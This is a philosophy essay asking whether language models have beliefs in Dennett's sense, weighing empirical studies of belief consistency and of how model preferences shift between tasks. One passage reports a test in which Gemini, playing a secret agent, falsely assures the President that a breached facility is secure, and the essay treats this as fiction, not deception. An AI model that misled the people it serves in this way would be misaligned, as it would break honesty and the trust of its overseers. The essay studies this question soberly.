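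They accept that on some theories, language agents may lack beliefs or desires. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief partly consists in dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. On another theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. Psychofunctionalists define mental states by the roles that scientists discover in human psychology, and a language agent may have nothing that plays those roles.

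The case based on Fodor is weaker than it looks. A sentence in the agent's file is about a party because English speakers use the word "party" that way, just as John's shopping list is about milk because of John. But Fodor wanted inner symbols to have content without depending on anyone else's thoughts. The language model also has to read the file, so whether the file holds the agent's beliefs or is only a notebook depends partly on whether the model understands it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to be an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence about how such models are disposed to act "not decisive".

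Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, draws the opposite conclusion. He uses "intentional stance" to mean a human instinct to ascribe a mind to anything that can hold even a partly sensible conversation. He thinks the instinct misleads us about language models, because the only thing happening inside them is digital electronics. They produce phrases like "I believe" because those phrases are common in their training data. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, had warned that the better these systems mimic human language, the more human we take them to be, and that words like "knows" and "believes" make this worse.

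Worden is right that our readiness to ascribe beliefs to something is poor evidence that it has them, but Dennett's test is whether the ascriptions predict behaviour. The argument from electronics would also count against people having beliefs, since Nozick's Martians could give a complete physical description of a stockbroker without mentioning beliefs. Dennett had rejected the argument's premise that such a description leaves nothing out.

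Another of Worden's arguments is a greater threat to Dennett. Worden holds that nobody can have a workable theory of what a large neural network will do, because the theory would have to list billions of weights and a tiny change in the input might completely change the output. If language models were that unpredictable, the intentional stance would also fail to predict them, and they would not be believers by Dennett's standard.

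List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, accepts the intentional stance as a method for identifying agents but not as a definition of agency. He treats its success as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not what makes them able to. Realists about belief argued similarly in the 1980s that the success of folk psychology was evidence of inner states, though List does not require those states to be sentences.

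List excludes thermostats and simple chess computers because we can explain them just as well without treating them as agents. But if a system is so complex that no other explanation is practical, he thinks we have good reason to ascribe agency to it. Which explanations are practical depends on who is explaining, and Dennett faced the same problem with the Martians. List can accept this, because our evidence for agency may depend on our limits even if agency itself does not.

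### Sixteen questions about one patient

Critics often object that language models cannot have beliefs because their answers change with the wording of the question. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asked models for probabilities and sometimes also told them how the answers would be scored. Telling them changed the answers by about 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was 0.07 for a GPT model in its stronger setting and 0.22 for a Llama model. Repeated answers to the same prompt varied by about 0.10, so much of the change may be noise.

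People's answers vary too, and nobody has to be perfectly rational to have beliefs. The question is whether a model's answers vary around something stable. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by checking whether a single degree of belief could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

They used 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked for three estimates of probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Some of the decisions were equivalent for anyone who simply maximises the expected score. For a patient, three of these would be, in paraphrase:

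- Order the test if the chance of disease is above one in three.
- Decide whether to order the test, given that missing the disease is twice as bad as testing a healthy patient.
- Decide whether to take a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model has one degree of belief, *z*, for each case. They related it to the probability *P* that the model says yes to a particular question:

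ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = α + β ln(*z*/(1 − *z*))

They estimated α and β separately for each question and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The larger β is, the more sharply the model switches from no to yes. Suppose a model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is one third, as the instructions above require. If *z* rises to one half, it says yes about 67 per cent of the time if β is 1, and about 97 per cent of the time if β is 5.

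They then estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. When they asked the best models for a probability and predicted from that probability alone, they got over 90 per cent of the predictive success they had from using all the other answers.

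Weaker models did much worse. They also treated equivalent questions differently, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra.

These results are good evidence against Worden's claim that we can't extrapolate from a network's behaviour in one case to its behaviour in another. The evidence is especially strong because Smolin and Wilder could fit their equation to two of the three areas and predict the best models' decisions well in the third. But all their questions concerned something with only two possible answers, and none required the model to pursue a goal over time.

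### What changes with the task

Predicting an agent also requires knowing what it wants, and language models' preferences look less stable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving a sum of money. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices, including some about which of two countries was better in various ways.

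The models' broad priorities hardly changed between contexts. Their rankings of 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96, though about 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For a typical pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

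Rewording the questions affected preferences less than changing the task did. In the choices about countries, one Llama model's preferences changed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts, but in only 3 of 30 comparisons between paraphrases.

Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude was the most sensitive to context and the smallest Llama model the least, while Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models were more consistent. These findings are compatible because Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in different terms, whereas Trhlik and colleagues changed the model's task. A person might also make different choices in a school essay and a video script without changing what she wants. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers users expect.

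### The model, the conversation or the character?

If the choices in a video script belong to its narrator, we may learn nothing about the model from them. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which Gemini played a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House. When the President asked whether there had been a breach, which the agent knew there had, Gemini assured him that everything was secure and described the agent's rigid posture and professional calm. It seems to have been writing fiction, so we can't conclude that it was trying to deceive anyone.

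When the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked about itself, it almost always dropped roles of this kind. But when they told it at the start that it was Qwen, a different language model, they had great difficulty getting it to stop saying so. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They suggest that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed what it believed it was. We can therefore use the stance to distinguish some pretending from believing, because someone who is only pretending will behave differently once the pretence is over.

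This still leaves open what the believer is. List holds that it would be the whole system that the computer implements, not the computer itself. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to it without settling whether they are real beliefs. Dennett similarly left that question open for the chess computer in 1971.

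Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's estimates depend on the particular conversation. They had two models reason about the same case five times, then collected several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers usually predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, but those that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models that answered the same questionnaires ten times disagreed with themselves 13 per cent of the time on average, and with one another 22 per cent of the time.

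By Dennett's criterion, we can ascribe a belief to the model if doing so helps us predict most of its conversations, and to a single conversation if it helps us predict only that one.

The character is a harder case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who works out everything her characters do from their beliefs and desires. On many theories, the characters would have real beliefs. To avoid this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that something has no mental states if someone else's thoughts about each of its actions explain that action, as with a puppet. This condition would exclude the Martians' puppets and Block's machine, whose programmers chose every reply. Dennett could adopt it only if he accepted that what produces behaviour matters.

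No human being thinks of each of Gemini's replies in advance, so the condition does not exclude Gemini. But it oddly makes whether the secret agent can have beliefs depend on whether Gemini has them. If Gemini has beliefs about what the agent would say, the agent is its puppet and has no beliefs. If Gemini has no beliefs at all, the agent is nobody's puppet and might have beliefs of its own.

### Predicting plausible text

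Developers first train a language model to predict text, so perhaps we should predict its answers by asking what text would plausibly come next. Worden thinks language models have no facts, only patterns of words. List had already considered a similar objection, that a language model is only a "stochastic parrot" whose outputs statistically fit its inputs. He answered it with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that accurate inner representations of the world would help a system predict text, so training might produce beliefs as a by-product. Their argument shows how a text predictor could come to have beliefs, but not that ascribing beliefs to it helps us predict its answers better.

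For most factual questions, the two methods give the same prediction, because a plausible answer is what a sensible and informed person would write. They can differ in fiction. If a story's narrator thinks the Earth is flat, in plausible text the Earth will be flat, but an informed agent who says what it believes will call it round. A defender of the stance can answer that the model wants to continue the story well and believes that this narrator would call the Earth flat.

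That is reasonable for a story, but if we invent a new desire whenever a prediction fails, we are treating the model like Dennett's lectern. Smith and colleagues argue that this is a particular danger with language models because we are unsure of both their goals and their beliefs. With an animal, we can usually guess that it wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and then work out what it believes from what it does. We could say that a language model wants to do well at its training task, but they compare this to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. If a model contradicts itself in ordinary conversation, we also have no actions apart from its words to show which statement it believes. They think that models that carry out tasks, such as writing software, may be easier to interpret.

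Asking what text is plausible may not be a real alternative to the intentional stance. Suppose a model has estimated the risk of disease at 40 per cent, and we want to predict whether it will accept a two-to-one bet. To work out which answer is plausible, we have to ask what a sensible person who thought the risk was 40 per cent would write, which means taking the intentional stance towards an imaginary author. We could avoid this by running a copy of the model, but then, like the Martians, we could predict every answer correctly without seeing why the answers fit together.

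### What a defender and a realist would conclude

A defender of the stance can conclude from Smolin and Wilder's results that the strongest models have beliefs about the patients, players and experiments. If attributing a single degree of belief to a model lets us predict its decisions from its estimates, and its estimates from its decisions, the model nearly meets Dennett's criterion, which also requires such predictions to work across a wider range of behaviour. The defender can add that weaker models' beliefs are less definite. She can also say that the models clearly prefer saving a life to receiving money, though there may be no fact about exactly how much money a life is worth to them, just as there may be no fact about some of what Ella believes.

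A realist will point out that *z* is a number the researchers calculated from the answers, not a state they found in the model. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Block's machine could do equally well if its programmers had stored consistent answers. But the realist can use the results to look for an inner state that varies with *z* from patient to patient and that changes all sixteen answers together when researchers alter it.

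Suppose researchers looked for such a state and found that a separate mechanism produced each answer, and that training had only made these mechanisms agree. A realist like Fodor would conclude that the model had no belief about the patient. Dennett could say that it had one, just as he said that Sally the robot shares Mary's beliefs although she runs a different program.
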